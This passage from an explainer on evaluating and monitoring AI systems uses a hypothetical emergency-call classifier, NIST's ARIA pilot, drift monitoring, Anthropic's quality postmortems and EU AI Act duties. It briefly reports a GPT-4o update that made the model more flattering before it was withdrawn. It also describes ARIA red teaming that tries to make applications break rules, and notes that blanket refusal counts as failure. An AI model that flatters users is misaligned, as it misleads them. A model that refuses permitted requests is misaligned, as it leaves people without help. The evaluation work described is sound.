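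When given the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right action in less than 44.2%. They did worse than the control group on conditions and no better on actions.

The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because people had left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the person added more later in only 7 of those. When the replies did include a relevant condition, people often failed to pick it out, since only about a third of the conditions suggested were relevant.

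Tests without human users didn't predict these failures. On exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores were unrelated to people's scores on the same scenarios. A supplier that tests its classifier with simulated dispatchers should therefore expect better results than real dispatchers would get.

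The study collected its data in the autumn of 2024, using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Current models are much stronger and may ask better questions, so the percentages are out of date. The scenarios were also fictional, and people with real symptoms might take more care, or might be too frightened to. The case for testing with real users doesn't depend on the exact figures, because nobody could have learned the size of the gap from the models' own scores.

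### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST designed its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) to observe what happens when people use AI. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe its pilot in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025). Five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals around dietary needs, and planning trips. Spoilers stood in for confidential information that an application must withhold.

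ARIA tests applications at three levels. Model testing uses a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules, for example by revealing an ending. In field testing, people use it as they might at home and then fill in a questionnaire. Withholding permitted information also counts as breaking the rules, because otherwise an application that refused every request would look perfectly safe.

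NIST (2025) takes the TS 5723 definition of robustness and adds that the circumstances include real-world contexts and what users expect. It calls this contextual robustness and measures it with the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain the calculation:

1. Expert annotators judge the conversations, and testers report their own impressions. Staff convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk.
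2. They summarise the answers to each question, and then all the questions, separately for annotators and testers. They use averages, or medians in field testing.
3. They combine annotators and testers into one score for each level.
4. The highest of the three levels becomes the overall score.

The pilot gave these results for three of the applications:

| | Trip planner | TV series | Meal planner |
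|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall risk score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns because the applications and tasks differ. The differences within a column are more informative. For example, a developer who ran only the fixed prompts would have thought the TV application fairly safe, but users gave it middling marks for helpfulness and completeness.

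The meal planner did worst on the fixed prompts, but its users were mostly satisfied. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators saw, that the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters a great deal for a user with a nut allergy.

Taking the highest score is sensible for a measure of risk because it prevents good results at one level from offsetting bad results at another, but it also exaggerates chance errors. If all three levels had a true risk of 3 and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score would average about 3.8. The pilot was small, with 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and the meal planner's 6.30 came from a handful of annotated conversations. CoRIx doesn't yet include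 a measure of uncertainty.

A dispatch centre can't use ARIA to get a system approved, because NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out certification and oversight as purposes. But the centre can borrow ARIA's design by using recordings for model testing, having actors try to trigger false flags for red teaming, and running a simulated shift for field testing. NIST published a manual for planning such evaluations in September 2026.

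### Deciding on a near miss

Before release, the centre compares the results with the thresholds that it and the supplier signed:

| Requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval for recall at least 80% | 79.4% | Narrowly failed |
| False alarm rate at most 3% | 2% | Passed |
| Noise lowers recall by at most 5 points | 7 points, interval from 2 to 12 | Undecided |

With a miss this narrow, both sides will be tempted to round up. They have better options.

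They can collect more data by running the system silently, which would leave patients no worse off than they are today. A new test on 470 arrests from that period would probably settle the question of recall. The report should include both tests, because a second attempt gives the system another chance to pass by luck.

They can narrow the domain of use, but this is easy to abuse. The classifier found only 12 of 20 arrests when the caller had a Turkish accent. Without those calls, it found 158 of 180, which raises the lower end of the interval to 82%, enough to pass. But the classifier would be no better, and the excluded callers, for whom it works worst, would still ring the same number. Narrowing is more defensible when the system can recognise the excluded calls, the dispatcher can see that it isn't working on them, and a test on new recordings confirms the result.

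They can add a human check, in which a second dispatcher could review every flag that the first one dismissed. The first dispatcher doesn't count as this check, because the intended use already assumes that the dispatcher decides. At 300 calls a day the classifier produces about 11 flags, so the review would add little work. In Copenhagen, it might have caught some of the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed despite an alert. It would not help with arrests that the classifier never flags.

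The centre can also refuse the system. Refusing has its own risk, because dispatchers would go on missing the arrests they miss now. But a centre that never refuses a system has no threshold for acceptance, and suppliers will notice. In this example, it is sensible to keep the flags hidden and run the larger test while the supplier works on noise.

### Independence and the test record

The supplier's engineers have to install the system and explain it, but they shouldn't choose the test recordings, settle disputed labels or decide which calls to exclude. Since the AI Act lets providers of most Annex III systems assess their own systems, the centre has to put these restrictions in its contract. The centre isn't fully independent either, because the manager who chose the supplier may want the choice to look good. An organisation with no stake in the purchase, such as a university hospital,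 could analyse the results.

Masking takes little extra work. In Copenhagen, the people who reviewed the calls and analysed the data didn't know which dispatchers had seen an alert, so they couldn't favour one group even if they wanted the system to succeed.

Another party can repeat the work only if the test record contains enough detail. For the classifier, that means at least:

- the intended use, the domain of use and the thresholds, with the date on which both sides signed them
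- the exact versions of the model and the software around it, the cut-off, what the screen looked like, and what training the dispatchers had
- the source of the calls, the method of labelling them, and the number lost at each stage, with reasons
- for every call, the score, the time of any flag, the time when the dispatcher recognised the arrest, and any outage
- the code for the analysis, and every departure from the plan.

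A trial report can easily leave out the number of lost calls. Copenhagen received 226,130 calls during the trial, the software processed 169,049, the random draw covered 5,242, and the main analysis used 654. A reader who saw only the last number would not learn about the outages. Bean and colleagues similarly replaced 98 participants because the models had failed to respond in time, and they reported doing so. That was reasonable in a study of advice, but a release test should count each of those cases as a failure.

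Registering a study's plan in advance shows what the testers decided before they saw results. Bean and colleagues did this and disclosed that they later changed the rule for when to stop collecting data. Blomberg and colleagues registered their trial in August 2019, almost a year after it began, so the registration can't show what they had planned at the start.

The supplier should also keep a working copy of the tested version. If the supplier rents a model that the provider later withdraws, nobody can repeat the test, but an outsider could still check the scoring from stored outputs.

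### Long trials and fast-changing models

By the time a careful study is published, the product has often changed. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. The four-site study of Epic's second sepsis model came out the same month, about four years after the model's release. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were already using the model. A supplier can reasonably object that by the end of a 14-month trial, it would no longer be selling the classifier that was tested.

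Both running a trial and skipping it can lead dispatchers to miss arrests. If the flags raise recognition by 5 percentage points, a trial that hides them for half of 2,500 arrests means dispatchers miss about 60 arrests they would otherwise have recognised. If the flags instead distract dispatchers and lower recognition by 5 points, immediate release means they miss about 110 more arrests a year. Without a comparison group, the centre might not notice for years, because recognition also varies with the season and the staff.

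The choice is less stark if the centre makes the trial part of the release. A region with twelve dispatch centres usually can't install a new system everywhere at once, so it could choose the order at random. The centres still waiting would serve as the comparison group, and the trial would hardly delay anyone.

Not every update needs a new trial. How dispatchers respond to a flag depends mainly on the display, the procedure and how often flags are false. If an update doesn't change these, the centre can run the new version alongside the old one without showing dispatchers its flags, and switch if it does at least as well. If an update changes how dispatchers work, for example through a new display or a cut-off that doubles the number of false flags, the centre should test with them again. The contract should specify which changes require a new trial, because neither side will be eager to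 start another after a long one.

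## Testing after deployment

Suppose the classifier passes its larger test by finding 85% of 470 arrests, and the dispatch centre switches on the flags. The 85% applies to the version of the system that was tested and to calls from one period. Recall may be different a year later, and the centre can only find out from diagnoses that arrive weeks after the calls.

### Why test results expire

One reason to test AI systems after deployment is drift, such as a change in the inputs. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, mentions that switching laboratory hardware can make a model's predictions fail.

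The relation between the inputs and the right answers can change too. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* calls this "concept drift", and uses "dataset drift" for a change in the inputs themselves. Suppose a public campaign teaches people to report "abnormal breathing", and callers start using the phrase for asthma attacks too. The phrase then becomes a weaker sign of cardiac arrest.

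A third cause is feedback from the system's own outputs, which can distort later test data as well as training data. If a flag leads a bystander to fetch a defibrillator and the patient's heart restarts before the crew arrives, the records may not show an arrest, and the centre would then count the correct flag as a false alarm.

Finally, someone may change the model, the software around it or the machines that run it. Changes in working practice can have similar effects. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, looks for signs of such changes in missing or late inputs. If the centre began every call with a recorded announcement, for example, the classifier would miss the caller's first words because the software would process the announcement instead.

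Performance doesn't always decline. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites work by Vela and colleagues, who found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and data set, but it cautions that this is not the share of deployed tools that will degrade. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examined a risk score used across US veterans' hospitals. It found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 and treated the start of the pandemic as a separate period of sudden drift, so a few years of minor drift are weak evidence that the next year will be similar.

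Averages over long periods can hide a temporary decline. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* tested software that reads emergency department notes. Its recall was 79% on the original test data and 76% on notes from the same hospital in 2018–2021. Only the quarterly figures showed that recall dipped around the first half of 2020.

### What draft 24029-3 requires after release

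The draft ISO/IEC standard on statistical robustness tests sets duties for every stage after release. At deployment, developers should check the effect of new hardware or software, including the effect of doing the same calculations in a different order. Order matters because computers round the result of each addition, and a large network does billions of them. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 gives 1.00 if the computer adds from left to right, but 1.01 if it adds the two small numbers first.

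During operation, the regular tests on current data must use the same thresholds as before release.

Keeping the thresholds stops a supplier from lowering them as performance declines, but it makes the test hard to pass with a small sample. The centre takes about 42 arrest calls a week. Suppose it can get a confirmed diagnosis for only ten of them each week, chosen regardless of whether the classifier flagged the call. After four weeks it has 40 confirmed arrests, and the classifier would have to find 37 of them for the lower end of the interval to reach 80%. A classifier whose recall is still 85% would fail that test about 87% of the time. The centre should therefore repeat the full release test about once a year, when it has some 470 confirmed arrests again, and use faster methods for warnings in between.

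A system that keeps learning after release must be tested on both new and old data, because a network can lose earlier skills as it acquires new ones. Suppose the classifier learns from calls in a newly added district, and its recall rises from 70% to 82% there but falls from 85% to 80% in the old district. If the old district accounts for four-fifths of arrests, overall recall drops from 82% to 80.4% despite the gain in the new district. A fall on old data can be harmless, for example if the recordings come from a telephone system that no longer exists. The draft requires developers to record both results but doesn't specify how to weigh them.

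A re-evaluation repeats the original tests and those run during operation. Testers also need the required record of changes to the network and its domain of use. Without it, they could not tell whether recall fell because the model got worse or because the calls got harder.

### Monitoring before the diagnoses arrive

The centre can combine several methods, which fail in different ways:

| Method | Needs diagnoses | Example | What it misses |
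|---|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | No | Share of internet calls, background loudness | Changes in what the same words indicate |
| Output statistics | No | Number of flags per week | Small falls in recall |
| Sampled labels | For the sample | A doctor reviews random calls without a flag | Rare errors, unless the sample is large |
| Control chart | Yes | Running total of missed arrests | Recent changes, until diagnoses arrive |
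| User reports | No | Dispatchers complain about false flags | Arrests that nobody knows the system missed |

Changes in input statistics give the earliest warning, but many are harmless. With 9,000 calls a month, a statistical test will detect a slight rise in background loudness that has no effect on recall. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study, describes earlier systems that monitor several signals together. One, CheXstray, combines image metadata, the model's predicted probabilities and a compressed representation of each image into a single measure of drift. A single measure is easier to monitor than dozens, but it still doesn't show whether the model's answers are wrong.

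The number of flags is also a poor guide to recall. At 85% recall and a false alarm rate of 2%, the classifier produces about 77 flags a week, and if recall fell to 75%, it would produce about 73. The weekly number varies by eight or nine in either direction by chance, so the centre would need about half a year to detect the difference reliably. A small rise in false alarms could completely hide the drop in recall.

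A direct way to find out how many cases a deployed system misses is to have experts check a random sample of its outputs. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could re-read a random sample of the X-rays that software had called normal. It considers reports of harm insufficient on their own, because people file few of them for medical devices. Random sampling is slow for emergency calls. Only about 30 in 9,634 unflagged calls concern a cardiac arrest, so a doctor would have to review about 320 to find one. Reviewing calls that scored just below the cut-off would find missed arrests faster, but the call centre would then have to weight the results to get a fair estimate of recall.

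Following up only flagged calls would be faster, but it would not measure recall, because the sample would exclude every arrest the classifier missed.

### Detecting a fall in recall from 85% to 75%

The centre can calculate how many confirmed arrests it needs to notice a serious decline. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of a false warning when recall is still 85%, and wants an 80% chance of a warning if recall has fallen to 75%. The corresponding points on a bell curve are 1.645 and 0.842, so the number is:

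((1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / 0.10)² ≈ 91

At ten confirmed arrests a week, that takes about nine weeks. By then the classifier will have missed about 38 arrests that it would have flagged before. If diagnoses arrive four weeks late, the number rises to about 55.

Nine weeks is also a slight underestimate, because the calculation treats the starting value of 85% as exact when it is an estimate from 470 arrests. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the requirement to about 118 arrests, or nearly 12 weeks. The easiest way to shorten the wait is to get more diagnoses. If hospitals confirmed all 42 arrests a week, reaching 91 would take just over two weeks.

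A control chart, such as the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, uses each diagnosis as soon as it arrives instead of waiting for a full batch. With a CUSUM chart, the centre adds 4 to a running total for each confirmed arrest the classifier missed and subtracts 1 for each one it found, but never lets the total fall below zero. The centre investigates when the total reaches 21.

The weights reflect how strongly each result points to a recall of 75% rather than 85%. While recall is 85%, the total tends to fall, and false warnings occur on average about once every 500 arrests, or roughly once a year. If recall drops to 75%, the total tends to rise and reaches 21 after about 59 arrests on average, or six weeks. A run of misses soon triggers a warning, though a single unlucky week does not.

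The centre should decide in advance how to respond to a warning. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for warnings and for stopping the system, a plan for returning to an earlier version, and retraining only after investigating the cause. For example, the centre might review recent calls when the chart reaches 21 and hide the flags if it reaches 35. Returning to the previous version would help if an update caused the decline, but not if callers had changed how they describe an arrest.

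### Who does the monitoring

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found few agreed methods for monitoring deployed AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, their NIST report (AI 800-4), draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

They sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The control chart above covers only functionality. Operational monitoring would detect a server outage, and human-factors monitoring would show that dispatchers had begun to ignore the flags. Human factors made up a larger share of the comments at the workshops than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

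Participants said they lacked trusted standards, were unsure what to measure, and had no clear plan for responding to an anomaly. Rao and colleagues also list who should do the monitoring as an unresolved question. It is difficult to settle in the dispatch example because the supplier understands the model, the centre has the calls, and the hospitals have the diagnoses. Unless a contract requires them to share this information, each can reasonably assume that someone else is checking recall.

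### Three faults at Anthropic

A model can get worse even when nobody has changed it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how faults in the company's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

The first fault began on 5 August, sending 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the problem worse on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people using the programming tool Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. Some had many misrouted, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

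The second fault, from 25 August, sometimes gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third involved a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable next word, which occasionally dropped that word. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

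Anthropic's usual checks, including benchmarks and initial releases to small groups, didn't catch the problems. The company says that its evaluations were too noisy, that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms.

The first fault was hard to detect with an average score. As a rough calculation, suppose a model normally passes 90% of tests and fails every test that goes to a wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, its score falls to about 89.3%. Detecting that drop with the same error rates as in the recall example would take about 11,000 tests. Logging which server handled each request and checking whether it was the right one would be much easier. Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production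 systems and develop tests that better separate working from broken versions.

The company had a similar problem in spring 2026, this time with the software around its models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three changes: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write shorter answers. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after release.

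User reports helped to expose both episodes. In the second, the user Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ (2026), Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the approach is useful because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. A dispatch centre could similarly track how many seconds into a call the flags appear.

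### Hosted models that change under their users

If the supplier rents a language model to summarise calls, the model runs on its provider's servers, and the provider can change it without notice. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and the company withdrew the update within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their results still applied.

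Many providers offer version pinning, which lets a customer request a particular dated version. Pinning prevents planned upgrades from reaching the customer unannounced, but the hardware, serving software and safety filters may still change. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of six OpenAI model names over two months, using a code that OpenAI supplies to identify the configuration behind each answer. They concluded that none of the names, including those of dated versions, was stable enough to identify a single system. A new code doesn't prove that the answers changed, so the study is stronger evidence that the names don't identify a single system than that the quality of the answers varied.

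Customers can also look for changes themselves. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a statistical test of whether the model is the same as before, with false alarms, missed changes and cost to keep low. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a very cheap method:

1. The tester sends the model a single letter, "x", and requests one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, along with the probabilities of the likeliest candidates.
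2. The tester repeats this several times, because the probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, and averages the logarithm of each candidate's probability.
3. Later, the tester does the same again and calculates how far the averages have moved.
4. To judge whether the difference could be chance, the tester shuffles the old and new replies together many times and checks how often a random split gives a difference at least as large.

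Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted models for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Hourly checks with their method would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. The method works only where the provider reveals the model's output probabilities, as 23% of the services they could reach on the OpenRouter platform did. It also can't show whether a change made the model better or worse.

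For that, the supplier needs a regression test, a fixed set of inputs that it reruns after every known or suspected change. By the rule of three, about 300 recordings are enough to catch a fault that affects 1% of calls at random. The supplier should run the test through the same servers and settings as real calls, since a separate test installation might not have the fault. Because a language model's wording varies between runs, the supplier should compare facts, such as whether the patient is breathing, and not the exact text.

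A regression test can't detect drift in the calls, because its recordings never change. Pinning a version can't detect it either, and works only as long as the provider keeps that version available. A supplier that uses both still has to monitor live calls.

### Monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act (Chapter IX) requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after release. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, and use them to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. For the classifier, waiting for complaints would not be enough. The technical documentation must include a monitoring plan.

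Under Article 72, deployers may provide the data, so the supplier depends on the dispatch centre for diagnoses. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system's operation according to its instructions and to inform the provider where relevant. The supplier should therefore specify in the instructions which diagnoses it needs and how often.

The Commission originally had to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the act that postponed the high-risk requirements, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers can therefore adapt their plans to their systems, but they can also more easily leave out any measurement of recall.

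EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health. The provider must report once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than:

- 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, in general
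- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The provider should therefore save the faulty version and its logs before installing a fix.

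Article 73 suits a sudden malfunction better than a gradual decline. With a recall of 85%, the classifier misses about six arrests a week, and most of these patients die. If each death counted as a serious incident, the supplier would file hundreds of reports a year about a system that performs as declared. If none counted, a fall in recall to 75% might also go unreported. The classifier would then miss 25 of every 100 arrests, but it would probably have missed 15 of those anyway, and nobody could say which deaths resulted from the decline. Reporting the decline itself would make more sense. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation page presents draft guidance and a reporting template from September 2025, after Article 73's 2 August deadline for the guidance.

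For medical devices, Article 73 requires suppliers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If the classifier counts as a medical device, its supplier would report deaths under medical device law instead.

The starting date is confusing. The postponement covers the requirements for high-risk systems and the rules that classify them, but not Articles 72 and 73, so Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists both articles as applying to AI in Annex I products since 2 August 2026. It is hard to see how a provider could evaluate compliance with requirements that don't yet apply, but one that begins monitoring now will at least have a baseline.

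### Substantial modifications and planned changes

Article 43 of the Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

Extending the classifier to calls in Polish would change its purpose. Replacing its speech recognition could affect its accuracy, so the supplier would have to test the new version to find out whether the change was substantial. If the centre made a substantial modification itself, it would take on the provider's duties under Article 25. A Commission document published on IPEX, an exchange platform for EU parliaments, lists guidelines on substantial modification as in preparation.

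Providers can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 explicitly does not treat changes as substantial if the provider determined them beforehand and described them in the technical documentation. The supplier could document a plan to retrain the classifier every three months on new recordings, with fixed tests and limits.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, develops this idea in more detail in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its guidance for makers of devices that contain AI. According to Vecchione's summary in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025)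 explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer with such a plan can make the changes it covers without a new application for each, but other changes still require one.

The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, while providers of most Annex III systems in the EU assess their own. A weak plan is therefore more likely to go unnoticed in the EU, unless the buyer asks to see it.

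Plans can also permit a slow decline in performance. If each new version's recall may be up to one percentage point below the previous version's, recall could fall from 85% to 75% over ten updates without breaching the plan. The supplier should compare every version with the original thresholds as well as with its predecessor, as draft 24029-3 requires during operation.

### Retirement

The draft recommends but does not require a final robustness assessment when a system is retired, and the assessment is easy to skip when people are focused on the new system.

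Retiring a system also changes the work of the people who used it. Dispatchers recognised 70% of arrests before the classifier was introduced. After several years of working with its flags, they may recognise fewer without them, so 70% is no longer a safe estimate. The centre could measure this in a simulated shift with the flags off and, if necessary, retrain dispatchers before it retires the classifier.

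If a provider withdraws a rented model, the centre may have only a few months to do this. It should also use that time to run the new system silently alongside the old one. Once the old model is gone, the centre can compare the two directly only if it has kept the old system's scores together with the recordings and diagnoses.
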